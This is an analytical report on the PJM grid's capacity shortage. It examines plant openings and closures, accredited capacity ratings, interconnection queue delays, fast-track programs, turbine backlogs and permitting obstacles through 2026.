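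Timing explains part of this. The auctions in July 2024 and July 2025 gave only about 10 months' notice, and the one in December 2025 gave 18 months. Neither is nearly enough time to build a large plant. PJM's investigation found that plants due to open by June 2027 had probably entered the interconnection queue between 2015 and 2021, so their developers made their decisions long before the price rose.

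It is too early to conclude that investors are ignoring the high prices. If a plant takes at least four years to complete, one begun right after the July 2024 auction would open around mid-2028 at the earliest. The July 2026 auction was therefore the first in which such a plant could have appeared, and only if everything had gone well.

Developers may also have seen the prices and doubted that they would last. Lahvis and colleagues argue that uncertainty about data center growth and PJM's repeated plans to change the market make investment unattractive. The cap may discourage developers too, and PJM, in its investigation, also blamed permits and slow equipment deliveries. Each of these explanations would account for the auction results, a price about ten times higher and few new plants. Those results show that capacity was short and that the higher price brought little new supply in time,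 but not which obstacle mattered most.

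## Plants opened and closed, and how much each counts

The January 2026 coverage said that old power plants in PJM were closing faster than companies could build new ones. PJM's *Regional Transmission Expansion Plan* (2026), published in April, also says that "generator retirements are outpacing new generator additions".

In 2024 and 2025, developers opened power plants in PJM with a full capacity of about 7,800 megawatts, and owners closed about 2,900 megawatts. But almost everything that opened was solar, which adds very little accredited capacity. Measured by accredited capacity, PJM lost more than it gained, although the loss was small compared with the growth in demand.

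### Openings and closures since 2022

The figures for new plants below come from *Construction Metrics* (Embert, 2026), a presentation by a PJM engineer, and are in megawatts at full capacity.

| Year | Gas | Solar | Wind | Batteries | Other | Total opened | Total closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1,983 | 1,074 | 0 | – | – | 3,056 | about 6,000 |
| 2023 | 3,279 | 1,301 | 282 | 61 | 54 (nuclear) | 4,977 | at most 5,700 |
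| 2024 | 5 | 4,451 | 286 | 43 | – | 4,785 | 1,868 |
| 2025 | 0 | 2,713 | 255 | 20 | 29 (coal) | 3,017 | 1,000 |
| 2026, to May | 940 | 847 | 13 | 16 | – | 1,815 | – |

The closure figures for 2022 come from PJM (2023), those for 2024 from S&P Global and those for 2025 from Monitoring Analytics. The figure for 2023 is an upper limit, calculated by subtraction. The market monitor's totals imply that about 55,700 megawatts closed from 2011 through 2025. PJM counted 47,200 from 2012 through 2022, and another 2,900 closed in 2024 and 2025, which leaves about 5,700 for 2011 and 2023 together. Even if all of that closed in 2023, more capacity opened over the four full years (15,800 megawatts) than closed (14,600).

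Closures have slowed sharply. They averaged 4,300 megawatts a year from 2012 to 2022, with a peak of 9,500 in 2015, and the 2025 total was less than a quarter of that average. For a long time PJM could lose more capacity than it gained, because it had a surplus and demand was flat. Over nearly 20 years, according to Graf, more than 50,000 megawatts closed, while investors built more than 40,000 and customers offered nearly 10,000 of demand response. Tom Rutigliano of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, said on the Kleinman Center for Energy Policy podcast that as recently as 2020 PJM had "almost an embarrassing amount of surplus power".

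The bigger change is in new plants. Developers completed about 23,000 megawatts of gas plants from 2015 to 2018, including 11,100 in 2018, but only 8,100 in the next four years. They added 3,279 megawatts in 2023, 5 in 2024, none in 2025 and 940 in early 2026. Embert counted only 413 megawatts of all types entering service "since January", so most of the 2026 total may date from the first weeks of the year.

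Sources give different totals for 2025. The market monitor counted 2,493 megawatts of new plants because it included only projects from PJM's older connection process, and solar accounts for most of the difference. On closures, PJM listed 15 units totaling 547 megawatts. The monitor's total is higher mainly because it included Indian River 4, a 410-megawatt coal unit in Delaware. Gas units made up 511 megawatts of the closures, among them two turbines at Elwood in Illinois and the 67-year-old Wagner 1 in Maryland.

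Owners had planned to close three times as much capacity as they did. In March 2025, S&P Global expected 2,488 megawatts of gas, 410 of coal and 167 of oil to close during the year. The coal unit closed, but most of the gas plants did not.

PJM's claim about closures makes more sense if it refers to planned closures. In 2025 it received closure notices for 30 units totaling 6,532 megawatts, about two-thirds of it coal. The largest plants were Rockport in Indiana, with 2,680 megawatts due to close at the end of 2028, and Kincaid in Illinois, with 1,112 megawatts due to close in November 2027. Including earlier notices, owners had asked to close 8,335 megawatts after 2025. Closures will speed up again if those owners go ahead, but many owners have changed their minds after giving notice.

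### Why owners closed plants

Coal accounts for 73% of the capacity that has closed since 2011 or is due to close by 2031, according to the market monitor. One reason is that drilling in the Marcellus Shale, a rock formation under the Appalachian region, lowered gas prices across much of PJM from about 2010. Gas plants could then sell electricity for less than many coal plants, which earned less from energy just as they were becoming expensive to maintain. About 80% of the remaining coal capacity is more than 40 years old.

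Environmental rules added to coal plants' costs, though some of the rules have probably already had most of their effect. Every coal unit still running in PJM meets the federal limits on mercury and other toxic air pollutants, and 98% of coal capacity has equipment to remove sulfur dioxide. More recent pressure has come from rules on water pollution and coal ash. After the Environmental Protection Agency updated its wastewater rules in 2020, the owners of Keystone and Conemaugh, two Pennsylvania plants with a combined capacity of about 3,400 megawatts, announced that they would stop burning coal by the end of 2028. Owners of another 2,700 megawatts told the agency they would stop burning coal rather than meet its coal ash rule.

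A 2021 Illinois law requires all fossil fuel plants to close by 2045, many of them much earlier, and limits the yearly emissions of investor-owned gas plants. It affects more than 10,000 megawatts. New Jersey's carbon dioxide limits become stricter in 2027 and 2035. Some companies have also promised, in legal settlements or public statements, to close plants such as Rockport.

PJM's list of 2025 closures does not give the owners' reasons. The two Elwood turbines were only 25 years old, so age is unlikely to be why they closed. PJM attributes most of the closures it expects in northern Illinois to the state law, but that does not establish why these two closed.

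Economic and policy causes of plant closures are also hard to separate. In its 2023 study, PJM compared each plant's expected income with the costs its owner would save by closing it. About 10,000 megawatts looked unprofitable, but 7,000 of those also faced an environmental rule that could close them. PJM counted the overlap under policy, which gave 25,000 megawatts of possible closures from policy and only 3,000 from economics. Counting every unprofitable plant under economics would have given 18,000 from policy and 10,000 from economics. A plant that barely makes money may stay open without a new rule but close with one, so regulation and cheap gas can both contribute to the same closure.

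### The 2023 forecast and what happened

The best-known figure in the debate comes from the same study, in which PJM said that 40,000 megawatts, or 21% of its capacity at the time, could close by 2030. About 6,000 megawatts had already closed in 2022, and owners had announced plans to close another 6,000. PJM judged the remaining 28,000 to be at risk of closing because of policy or poor earnings.

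PJM's cautious assumptions raised its forecast of plant closures. It assumed that the owners of 4,400 megawatts would close their units rather than install equipment to meet a proposed EPA rule on nitrogen oxides, the Good Neighbor Plan. It also assumed that owners would close unprofitable plants as soon as their capacity commitments ended, and that no closed plant would return. It estimated capacity income from the auction for 2023/2024, before prices jumped. America's Power (2023), a coal industry group, nevertheless warned that near-term coal closures could exceed the forecast "by a wide margin".

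PJM expected 34,000 megawatts of power plants to close from 2023 through 2030. At most 8,500 closed in the first three years, and owners have asked to close another 8,300 by 2031. Together that is about half of the forecast. It is too early to judge the forecast, because PJM expected many of the closures near the end of the period, including 5,800 megawatts in Illinois in 2030.

PJM's *Policy-Driven Generation Retirement Analysis* (2026) estimates closures caused by policy at 15,706 megawatts through 2030, down from 25,000 in PJM's 2023 study. About 10,400 megawatts of this is coal and 5,000 is gas. State laws account for a third of the total, and federal rules, or company promises influenced by them, account for the rest. The new estimate is still uncertain, and PJM used it only as background information because the calculation required so many assumptions about which plants would replace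 the closed ones.

One likely reason for fewer closures is that the Good Neighbor Plan is no longer in force. The Supreme Court suspended it in June 2024, and the EPA is now reconsidering it. The sharp rise in capacity prices in July 2024 also gave owners a reason to delay closing plants.

The 2023 study was wrong about new plants too. In its pessimistic scenario, PJM expected developers to open 48,000 megawatts of wind and solar from 2022 through 2030. They opened about 10,400 in the first four years, roughly half the pace required. PJM also expected less growth in demand than it does now. These errors partly canceled out, so the study was still a good warning about the reserve margin, though a poor guide to its causes. PJM staff had projected that the margin would shrink from 23–26% in 2023 to 5–15% in 2030 (Argus Media, 2023), and the July 2026 auction left a margin of 14.7% for 2028/2029.

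### Closures that owners canceled or the government stopped

An owner who wants to close a plant must notify PJM at least two quarters ahead. PJM then checks whether the closure would overload power lines. PJM cannot order a plant to stay open, but it can ask the owner to keep the plant running at FERC-approved rates while utilities upgrade the lines.

Owners can also withdraw their notices, and did so for 30 units totaling 8,610 megawatts between March 2020 and March 2025, according to PJM's *Generation Deactivation Notification Update* (2025). Thirteen units burned oil, eight gas and three coal, and six were nuclear. The nuclear units probably made up most of the total, since nuclear units are usually around 1,000 megawatts each. Nearly half of the 30 units were in Illinois, where the same law that will close fossil fuel plants also expanded subsidies for nuclear power.

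Higher capacity prices probably also saved some plants. The owner of Elgin, a gas plant of about 540 megawatts in Illinois, reversed its plan to close the plant in September 2024, less than two months after prices jumped. P3 (2026), a trade group for power plant owners, includes Elgin in a list of more than 12,000 megawatts of "new generation" that it cites as proof that the market is working. Keeping Elgin open preserves supply PJM already had but doesn't add any.

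Under section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, the Department of Energy can order a plant to keep operating in an emergency. It issued five orders under this section in PJM in 2025. Three required Constellation Energy to keep Eddystone units 3 and 4, near Philadelphia, available. PJM (2026) reported no closures in Pennsylvania in 2025, though there might have been some without these three orders. The other two allowed Wagner 4 in Maryland to run for more hours than its environmental limits permit, but did not prevent a closure.

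The first Eddystone order ran from May 30 to August 28, 2025. The department based it on an emergency caused partly by a shortage of power plants, and a group of state advocates, the Joint Consumer Advocates (2025), asked it to reconsider. Charles River Associates' *Grid Under Pressure* notes that each order lasts only 90 days, but that the department has renewed them repeatedly and will probably use them more widely. The firm expects federal orders, higher capacity prices and changes in state policy to keep many planned closures in doubt. This makes PJM's supply of old plants less certain to shrink over the next few years, but plants kept open by 90-day orders are a poor basis for planning several years ahead.

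### How PJM changed its capacity ratings

PJM's counted supply can also fall without any plant closing. PJM used to rate coal, gas and nuclear plants by their average breakdown rates, so a gas turbine that was out of action 6% of the time when PJM needed it counted at 94% of its full size. This works well if plants break down independently, because most of the others are still running when one fails, but cold weather can stop many gas plants at once, as it did in December 2022. A plant can have a good average for the year and still be unavailable during the few hours when a shortage is most likely.

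PJM's current method measures how much each type of plant helps in those hours. FERC approved an early version for wind, solar and batteries in 2021. On February 24, 2023, the day the forecast of closures came out, PJM's board told its members to work on better models of winter risk and on ratings that reflect each plant's contribution to reliability, Utility Dive reported. The board cited the December storm as a reason. PJM first applied the current method to gas, coal and nuclear plants in the July 2024 auction.

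For 2027/2028, the rating is 61% for a gas turbine, 58% for a battery that can discharge for four hours and 8% for solar panels that turn to follow the sun. The solar rating is low because much of the risk in PJM's model falls on winter mornings and evenings, when there is little or no sunlight. Adding more solar lowers the rating, since new panels help in hours that existing panels already cover. In 2023 PJM estimated that 5.2 megawatts of solar could replace one megawatt of a coal, gas or nuclear plant. At the 2027/2028 ratings, 7.6 megawatts of solar match one megawatt of gas turbines.

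PJM has about 88,400 megawatts of gas plants, so each percentage point off their average rating removes almost 900 megawatts of counted supply. The shortage grows by less than that, because PJM's requirement also falls when ratings do. The 5.3-point increase in the target reserve margin since 2024/2025 is a better measure of the effect on the shortage. At the peak demand forecast for 2028/2029, the higher target requires about 8,800 more megawatts of plants at full size, three times as much as owners closed in 2024 and 2025 combined. Not all of that increase comes from the new view of winter failures, since PJM also updates its data on demand and the mix of plants.

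Rutigliano considered the change overdue. He said PJM had replaced coal with gas without noticing that gas plants were less reliable in winter, and that when it did the calculation in about 2023, it found it lacked the surplus it needed. The market monitor thinks PJM may now overstate the winter risk. But if Rutigliano is right, part of the old surplus never existed, because the plants were no more dependable before PJM lowered their ratings.

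### The balance for 2025

The table compares the plants that opened and closed in 2025 by how much each counts. It uses the 2027/2028 ratings for solar, batteries and gas turbines, and treats all gas units as turbines. It assumes round figures of 40% for wind and 80% for coal and other plants.

| Type of plant | Full size (MW) | Rating | Accredited capacity (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar opened | 2,713 | 8% | 217 |
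| Wind opened | 255 | 40% (assumed) | 102 |
| Coal opened | 29 | 80% (assumed) | 23 |
| Batteries opened | 20 | 58% | 12 |
| Total opened | 3,017 | – | 354 |
| Gas closed | 511 | 61% | 312 |
| Coal closed | 410 | 80% (assumed) | 328 |
| Other plants closed | 79 | 80% (assumed) | 63 |
| Total closed | 1,000 | – | 703 |
| Net change | +2,017 | – | −349 |

Openings exceeded closures by about 2,000 megawatts at full size but fell short by about 350 megawatts in accredited capacity. The assumed ratings do not change the direction of this result, since there would still be a loss of about 110 megawatts if wind counted at its full size and every coal and other plant at only 61%. Without the closure of one coal unit, Indian River 4, openings and closures would have been nearly equal in accredited capacity.

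For 2022 through 2025, the same calculation gives roughly 4,400 to 5,400 megawatts opened, depending on how highly the new gas plants are rated, and at least 6,500 megawatts closed, not counting any closures in 2023. Measured by accredited capacity, plants did close faster than new ones opened, mainly because of the large coal closures at the start of the period.

Demand growth was much larger than the net loss of capacity in 2025. Peak demand in any one year depends heavily on the weather, so the trend is a better guide than the difference between two summers. In its 2025 forecast, PJM expected its summer peak to rise from about 154,100 megawatts to 209,900 by 2035, or 3.1% a year. Actual electricity use was growing at nearly the same rate, 3.0% in 2025, according to Monitoring Analytics (2025). Growth of 3.1% adds about 4,800 megawatts to the peak in the first year, and PJM would need roughly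 4,400 megawatts more accredited capacity to stay equally reliable.

If owners had closed nothing in 2025, the new plants would have covered only about 8% of that need. Closures widened the gap, but most of it came from rising demand and the small contribution of new plants. Meeting one year's growth would take about 7,300 megawatts of gas turbines or 55,000 megawatts of solar. Developers opened more gas capacity than that in 2018, though they had ordered the equipment and begun construction years earlier. The gas plants that opened in early 2026 added at least 570 megawatts of accredited capacity at the same rating, more than everything that opened in 2025.

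## Where proposed plants stall between application and operation

In May 2026, developers held agreements to connect about 49,700 megawatts of new plants to PJM's grid, three times as much as they had opened in the previous four years. They had started building only about a third of the planned capacity. Developers of another 220,000 megawatts had applied in April, but PJM does not expect to finish studying those projects until 2028.

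### The path of a project

A developer first secures a site and applies to PJM. For the round that closed on April 27, 2026, applicants had to submit a signed study agreement, technical data, proof of their right to use the land, and two deposits, according to PJM's *Cycle 01 Application Reminders* (2026). One deposit pays for the studies and the other is a financial commitment to the project.

PJM studies the applications in groups called cycles, each with three phases. Engineers use a model of the grid to find the lines and equipment that would overload if the whole group connected. Developers pay for the upgrades needed to prevent these overloads, and several projects can share an upgrade. At the end of a phase, each developer has to put up more money or withdraw. PJM then takes the withdrawn projects out of the model and repeats the calculations (Lauver, 2026, *Cycle Schedule Update*).

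| Step | Plan for the 2026 cycle | Average in the first transition cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Application review | 91 days | – |
| Phase 1: first estimate of the effect on the grid | 120 days | 120 days |
| Phase 2: detailed analysis | 180 days | 183 days |
| Phase 3: final study of the upgrades | 181 days | 152 days |

The plan comes from Power Magazine's *PJM’s First Reformed Queue Cycle Draws 811 Projects, 220 GW* (2026), and the averages come from PJM's *Transition Period Interconnection Studies Processing Time and Metrics* (2026). In the first transition cycle, PJM studied a group of older applications under its new rules. The cycle's three phases took 455 days in all, but about 23 months passed from the start of Phase 1 in January 2024 to the final agreements in December 2025. Decision points, repeated calculations and negotiations probably took up most of the difference.

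Construction and grid upgrades follow the interconnection agreement. Near the end, the local utility sends grid power to the plant so the developer can test it, a step called backfeed. These steps can take longer than the studies. The 23 battery projects in the first transition cycle were planned to open between May 2027 and February 2030, according to Energy-Storage.news' *PJM awards interconnection agreements to 23 BESS resources*. That is 17 months to a little over four years after the agreements.

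### How the queue clogged

PJM used to study projects one at a time, in the order developers applied. This let speculative projects pile up, because a developer could hold a place in line without being ready to build. When a project dropped out, PJM sometimes had to redo its studies of the projects behind it.

The number of new applications nearly tripled in four years. At the start of 2022, almost 2,500 projects totaling about 225,000 megawatts were waiting, according to PJM (2022). More than 95% of that capacity was wind, solar or batteries.

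PJM stopped studying new applications that year and proposed to replace "first-come, first-served" with "first-ready, first-served", under which developers have to show progress to stay in the queue. FERC accepted the change on November 29, 2022 (PJM 2026), and the transition began in July 2023. In October 2022, the organization of PJM's state regulators had complained that the new process would be too slow, because PJM planned to take 710 days for a study while FERC was proposing a national maximum of 555, according to pv magazine USA's *All 13 states in PJM grid region* (2022).

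PJM began with the 734 oldest projects in its backlog. Daily Energy Insider's *PJM Interconnection expected to clear 300 new generation projects in 2024* reported that 118 of them dropped out or failed to post the new deposits. Another 308 were unlikely to need major grid upgrades, so PJM moved them to an expedited "Fast Lane". The remaining 308, totaling about 46,000 megawatts, went into the first transition cycle.

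Most of the projects in PJM's Transition Cycle 1 withdrew. PJM studied 306 projects in Phase 1, 216 in Phase 2 and 130 in Phase 3. Those that withdrew had spent an average of 536 days in the cycle. T&D World's *PJM Completes Transition Cycle 1 Interconnection Studies* lists the final projects as two transmission lines and 128 power projects totaling 17,400 megawatts. Of that capacity, 56% was solar, 25% wind, 10% batteries and only 3% gas.

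Those 17,400 megawatts would provide roughly 4,000 megawatts of accredited capacity at the capacity ratings used for the 2025 balance of openings and closures. Even if developers built every project, that capacity would cover less than one year's growth in demand.

The second transition cycle began with 450 projects, and 270 reached Phase 2. The cycle's final phase started in July 2026, and PJM expects agreements in early 2027. Developers who applied too late for either transition cycle had to apply again in 2026, according to the American Public Power Association.

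### The first new cycle

PJM reopened the queue in April 2026 for the first time since 2022 (Zhang 2026, *PJM opens up interconnection requests for first time in 4 years*) and received 811 applications. The table shows how many megawatts developers proposed, how many PJM accepted and how many were left when the studies began.

| Type | Applied, April | Accepted, August | Entered Phase 1, September |
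|---|---|---|---|
| Gas | 105,800 | 99,800 | 81,100 |
| Batteries | 67,500 | 60,000 | 50,100 |
| Nuclear | 17,900 | 17,300 | 17,600 |
| Solar | 14,800 | 11,800 | 9,400 |
| Solar with batteries | 8,900 | 7,500 | 6,000 |
| Wind | 4,700 | 3,900 | 3,500 |
| Other | 700 | 1,200 | 900 |
| Total | 220,200 | 201,500 | 168,600 |
| Number of projects | 811 | 715 | 617 |

The August figures come from PJM's *Over 700 New Generation Projects Accepted Into First Cycle* (2026), and the September figures come from *Over 600 Projects Enter Phase 1 of PJM’s New Interconnection Process* (2026), an article on PJM's news site, PJM Inside Lines.

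Gas made up almost half of the new applications, whereas wind, solar and batteries had filled nearly the whole queue in 2022. This change matters for judging PJM's part in the shortage, because developers who wanted to build new gas plants when capacity prices jumped in July 2024 had no ordinary way to apply. The queue had already been closed for two years, and it stayed closed for another 21 months.

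The 220,000 megawatts in new applications are a poor guide to how much capacity will open. Nearly a quarter had left the queue by the time Phase 1 began. PJM refunds the readiness deposits of projects that leave before then, so applying was a fairly cheap way to keep the option to build. Of the 294,000 megawatts PJM had processed since 2020, about 77,000, or 26%, were operating or still cleared to connect by March 2026. The same share of the new applications would be about 58,000 megawatts. The stricter rules should raise that share, although no group of projects has yet completed the new process.

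Phase 1 began on September 28, two months later than PJM had planned in April. If the later phases slip by the same amount, developers will reach the final decision point in about April 2028.

### Fast tracks for selected projects

PJM created several faster routes while the ordinary queue was closed or slow. It processed about 26,000 megawatts through one of them, the Fast Lane, according to its *Interconnection Reform Progress Fact Sheet* (2025), but those projects were already in the queue.

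The Reliability Resource Initiative, which FERC approved in February 2025 as a one-time exception, was open to newcomers. PJM chose 51 projects that would together provide more than 9,300 megawatts of dependable capacity. It added them to the second transition cycle, ahead of the projects waiting for the queue to reopen, and expects them to operate by 2030 or 2031. Most will not have interconnection agreements before early 2027.

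Chestnut Run, one of the largest of the chosen projects that PJM described as "shovel-ready", was still at the "pre-application stage" with Ohio's siting board in April 2026, according to P3. The $2 billion, 1,300-megawatt gas plant is planned for Carroll County (Marcellus Drilling News, *PJM Rejects Waiver to Make Changes in OH $2B Gas-Fired Power Plant*, 2026). The developer later asked to change the project because of the backlog for gas turbines. PJM objected that a waiver would be unfair to other developers (Howland, *PJM opposes waiver for $2B gas-fired plant in fast-track interconnection review*, 2026), and FERC refused it in July (Howland, *FERC denies waiver for $2B gas-fired plant in PJM’s fast-track review*, 2026). Being on the fast track had not helped the developer get a turbine sooner, and the rules that kept the studies moving made it harder to change the project in response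 to the delay.

A newer program, the Expedited Interconnection Track, deals with permits more directly. PJM can accept up to ten projects a year in 2026 and 2027. Each must offer at least 250 megawatts of accredited capacity, be able to operate within three years, and have a commitment from a state authority to help speed up its siting permits. PJM aims to offer accepted projects an agreement within ten months.

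PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Accepts First Expedited Interconnection Track Projects* (2026) named the first three projects in October. Together they total 2,115 megawatts at full output. Two are batteries planned by the energy company ENGIE, 860 megawatts in Pennsylvania and 800 in Ohio, and the third is a 455-megawatt upgrade to the Hunterstown gas plant in Pennsylvania. All three should open in mid-2029. If the batteries can discharge for four hours, they would count for about 960 megawatts of accredited capacity at the 2027/2028 rating.

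Advanced Energy United, a trade group for clean-energy companies, had predicted in *PJM Stalled the Clean Energy Transition* that the program's rules would "effectively block" new wind, solar and battery projects. The first round proved the prediction wrong for batteries, though perhaps not for wind and solar. A solar farm with an 8% rating would need a full size of more than 3,000 megawatts to reach 250 megawatts of accredited capacity.

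Other shortcuts use existing connections. FERC has let PJM transfer a closing plant's connection rights to a replacement, and has approved rules that let a battery or other new plant share a connection that an existing plant does not fully use. *PJM eyes option to jumpstart surplus interconnection pathway* (Howland, 2026) reports that PJM's sharing process had produced little as of August 2026, while the neighboring grid operator MISO was studying about 15,000 megawatts of such projects and SPP, another neighbor, about 14,000, mostly batteries. Observers blamed PJM's rules for hindering projects that combine technologies.

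In November 2026, PJM proposed another change to the ordinary process. Under its Fast Energization plan, it would study power plants and large loads together, require financial commitments earlier, and cut the projected study time from two years to one, according to PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Plan Would Cut Interconnection Process Time in Half* (2026). FERC has yet to rule on the plan. But John Miller of the Corporate Energy Buyers Association argued in *The Mid-Atlantic region needs energy solutions* (2026) that a combined "mega queue" would slow both new plants and new customers. Fewer separate studies should save time, but PJM could also have to repeat more calculations when uncertain data center projects withdraw.

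So far the fast tracks have given projects study places and target dates but added very little power. Most of the capacity they selected should come online between 2029 and 2031, after the delivery years for which PJM's auctions have already fallen short.

### What has happened to projects with agreements

PJM engineer Nora Embert's presentations show how far projects had advanced after signing, in megawatts at full size.

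| Status | January 2026 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Engineering and procurement | 21,529 | 26,169 |
| Under construction | 8,220 | 12,669 |
| Under construction, partly in service | 3,245 | 3,220 |
| Suspended | 9,795 | 7,647 |
| Total | 42,789 | 49,705 |

More than half of the May total was still in engineering and procurement, when developers finish designs and order equipment. Some of these projects may be progressing normally, since many agreements were only a few months old. The 7,647 megawatts in suspension are a clearer sign of trouble.

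Between the two counts, projects totaling 3,774 megawatts moved from engineering and procurement to construction, Embert reported, but only 413 megawatts entered service. Projects totaling 9,768 megawatts withdrew, equal to 23% of the January total, including 990 megawatts that had reached the construction stage. The overall count still rose because the first transition cycle had just added about 17,000 megawatts of new agreements.

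About 35% of projects' due dates for producing their first test power slipped in the latest quarter. By the end of September, PJM counted 49,000 megawatts of projects with agreements and acknowledged that many of them were "either not being built at all" or facing delays.

Developers in PJM have signed agreements for about 103,000 megawatts since 2020. By March 2026, 23,000 had entered service, 26,000 had withdrawn, and 54,000 had clearance but were not yet operating. A signed agreement is therefore weak evidence that a plant will be built. Across the United States, 41% of projects that signed between 2000 and 2022 eventually withdrew, according to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory figures that Jeff St. John cites in the Canary Media article *PJM has finally greenlit a lot of new clean power*. The share withdrawn in PJM, about a quarter, looks better, but it is measured in megawatts rather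 than projects, and many of the agreements are too recent for their outcome to be clear.

### The reasons developers give for missing deadlines

An interconnection agreement sets milestones, such as dates for obtaining permits or starting construction. A developer who is going to miss one has to ask PJM for more time and give a reason. Embert recorded these reasons for 2025:

| Reason | Requests |
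|---|---|
| Permitting delays | 40 |
| Equipment delays | 30 |
| Other equipment problems | 6 |
| Utility moved the date for supplying test power | at least 14 |
| Utility construction delays | 4 |
| Other | 19 |

Permitting was the most common single reason, which supports the complaints from PJM's leaders. But it accounted for only slightly more requests than the two kinds of equipment problem combined, 40 compared with 36. Over a longer period, from 2023 through the end of 2025, permitting accounted for 29% of requests, supply chains for 23%, and utility or testing issues for 20%, according to Embert. The remaining 28% were classed as "other", which included land ownership, changes of owner and trouble hiring a construction contractor.

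These figures count requests, not megawatts, so five small solar farms waiting for county permits count five times as much as one 1,000-megawatt gas plant waiting for a turbine. Since most approved projects are wind, solar or batteries, the counts mainly reflect problems with those projects and may be a poor guide to delays at gas plants.

The list also leaves out developers who withdrew without asking for more time. It relies on what developers told PJM, and they may have more than one problem. PJM seldom refuses requests for more time, and it approved 99 of 111 in 2025.

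### Turbines and other equipment

A large gas plant needs turbines that only a few manufacturers can make. Data center developers and utilities across the country have already ordered as many as those manufacturers can build for years, so a plant developer who orders now joins a second queue, outside PJM's control. In January 2026, Jennifer Hiller of the Wall Street Journal put the wait at four or five years.

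St. John reports that turbine backlogs and competition for construction firms have stretched the time to complete a gas plant to between five and seven years. Advanced Energy United, whose members sell alternatives to gas, gives "5 to 7+ years" for the critical components alone, which is hard to reconcile with Hiller's estimate. Most of the evidence fits a wait of four or five years for the turbine and five to seven years in total for the finished plant.

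The wait also pushes developers to commit money early. A developer who reserves a turbine before PJM finishes its studies might be left without an affordable grid connection, but waiting for the connection agreement delays the turbine order by about two years. At its announced price and size, Chestnut Run would cost about $1,540 per kilowatt, so a 1,000-megawatt plant at that rate would cost more than $1.5 billion.

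Battery projects don't have to wait for gas turbines. Tom Rutigliano told St. John that developers can build them about two years faster than gas plants. Aurora Energy Research, an analysis firm, found that four-hour batteries cost about as much as efficient gas plants and are a better deal than simpler gas turbines. Data center companies in the region have mostly preferred gas, which can run around the clock.

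Every type of plant needs transformers, which raise its voltage to match the grid, and circuit breakers, which disconnect it when something fails. A solar farm with its panels in place may be unable to operate because one transformer has not arrived. Utilities need the same equipment for their own lines and for data centers. PJM's records combine all equipment delays, so they do not show how many projects are waiting for transformers rather than turbines or breakers.

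Gas plants also depend on pipelines with enough spare capacity to supply them in winter, when homes need gas for heating. If the nearest pipeline is full, the developer has to wait for an expansion that needs its own permits. PJM's list has no category for pipelines, so the milestone records can't confirm Mark Christie's complaint about blocked pipelines, though it may be correct.

### Permits and late grid upgrades

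A project may need zoning approval, an environmental review and a state siting certificate. St. John reports that opposition to wind and solar is growing in the rural areas where developers want to build them, and state attempts to override local objections could lead to long lawsuits.

Illinois and Virginia have begun to adopt policies that favor clean-energy permits, though progress is slow, while Ohio has made permits harder to get. Manu Asthana's complaint about a "hostile siting and permitting regime" therefore needs qualification. Some rules hinder wind and solar, others hinder fossil fuels, and much of the delay may come from slow procedures. Permitting requests broken down by state or type of plant would help separate these explanations, but PJM does not publish them.

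Utilities can also delay a finished project. They build the short lines and substations that connect a plant, and the upgrades deeper in the network. The first transition cycle needed 74 of these deeper upgrades by its last phase. David Mindham of EDP Renewables, a large developer, told St. John that utilities want several years even for simple work. Halcyon, which analyzes energy data, found that upgrades for new plants in PJM were far more likely to miss their completion dates than other grid projects.

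Abe Silverman, now an energy researcher at Johns Hopkins University, blames the utilities' incentives. A utility earns a regulated profit on lines it pays for itself, but not on upgrades that a developer pays for, so it has a reason to use scarce equipment and workers on its own projects first. The Halcyon comparison is consistent with this, but the utilities may not be at fault, since upgrades for new plants often depend on developers who change their plans or withdraw.

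Upgrade costs vary as much as the timing. For batteries in the first transition cycle, they averaged $190 per kilowatt but ranged from less than $15 to more than $400. The developer of a 100-megawatt battery could therefore owe less than $1.5 million or more than $40 million, and would find out only after paying to enter the studies. This helps explain why so many projects leave at the decision points.

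Better records would settle some of these questions. The *Generator Interconnection Interim Progress Report*, from the power consulting firm Grid Strategies, recommends that grid operators report more on the construction of upgrades after developers sign agreements.

### Is the queue still to blame?

PJM argues that its queue is no longer the main obstacle. In March 2026, its vice president of planning, Jason Connell, wrote that 54,000 megawatts of proposed plants needed nothing more from PJM and that developers named permitting as their greatest problem. That same month, David Mills told the governors of Illinois and New Jersey that the queue was "open for business" and that PJM would process a new application in one to two years (Mills, 2026).

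Connell also noted that developers had withdrawn 74% of the capacity PJM had processed since 2020. He took this as evidence that many projects had been speculative. But developers also withdraw serious projects for reasons such as high upgrade costs and long delays, including studies that take six years, so the percentage alone doesn't show how many projects were speculative.

Clean-energy groups think earlier delays caused much of the current problem. Advanced Energy United says that projects totaling 174,000 megawatts have withdrawn since 2022, and that nobody can know how many of them a faster queue would have saved. In *PJM's Speed to Power Problem and How to Fix It*, the clean-energy research group RMI calls interconnection "central" among the factors PJM controls.

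The best evidence for their view comes from interviews Silverman did for a 2024 report. Many developers told him they had stopped work on permits, sites and equipment orders because they did not know when PJM would finish its studies. Some had been waiting since 2018. While they waited, the pandemic and inflation raised their costs, and the prices they had counted on when they applied no longer covered the project. Such a developer could leave the queue in 2025 without a permit or a transformer, and PJM would record a permitting or equipment delay that its own slow studies had helped cause.

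That weakens PJM's use of the milestone records, but it doesn't mean a faster queue would have prevented the capacity shortage. Advanced Energy United cites a Grid Strategies analysis that found connecting just 15% of the proposed plants would probably have added more than 10,000 megawatts of accredited capacity and saved up to $7 billion in the 2025/2026 auction. If the queue held between 225,000 and 300,000 megawatts, those plants would have needed an average accreditation rating of 22% to 30%. That is plausible for a mix with plenty of wind and batteries, but far too high for one that was mostly solar.

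The group also says that fossil fuel plants made up 66% of new capacity in PJM from 2013 to 2023, compared with 10% in Texas and almost none in several other regions. PJM's slow queue probably contributed to this difference, as did cheap gas from the Marcellus Shale and Texas's better conditions for wind and solar.

PJM's studies are no longer delaying the 49,700 megawatts of proposed plants that have agreements, although past study delays may still be slowing them indirectly. The queue remains an obstacle for most new gas plants, because developers could not apply until April 2026 and will not get agreements before 2028. How much that wait matters in practice depends on whether they order turbines in the meantime.

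Missing an application window also delays projects. Oklo, which develops small nuclear reactors, said that losing its place in the current cycle would delay a 750-megawatt project in Virginia by at least 18 months (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects Oklo complaint seeking to reinstate project*). Mills's figure of one to two years covers the studies but not the wait for the next cycle.

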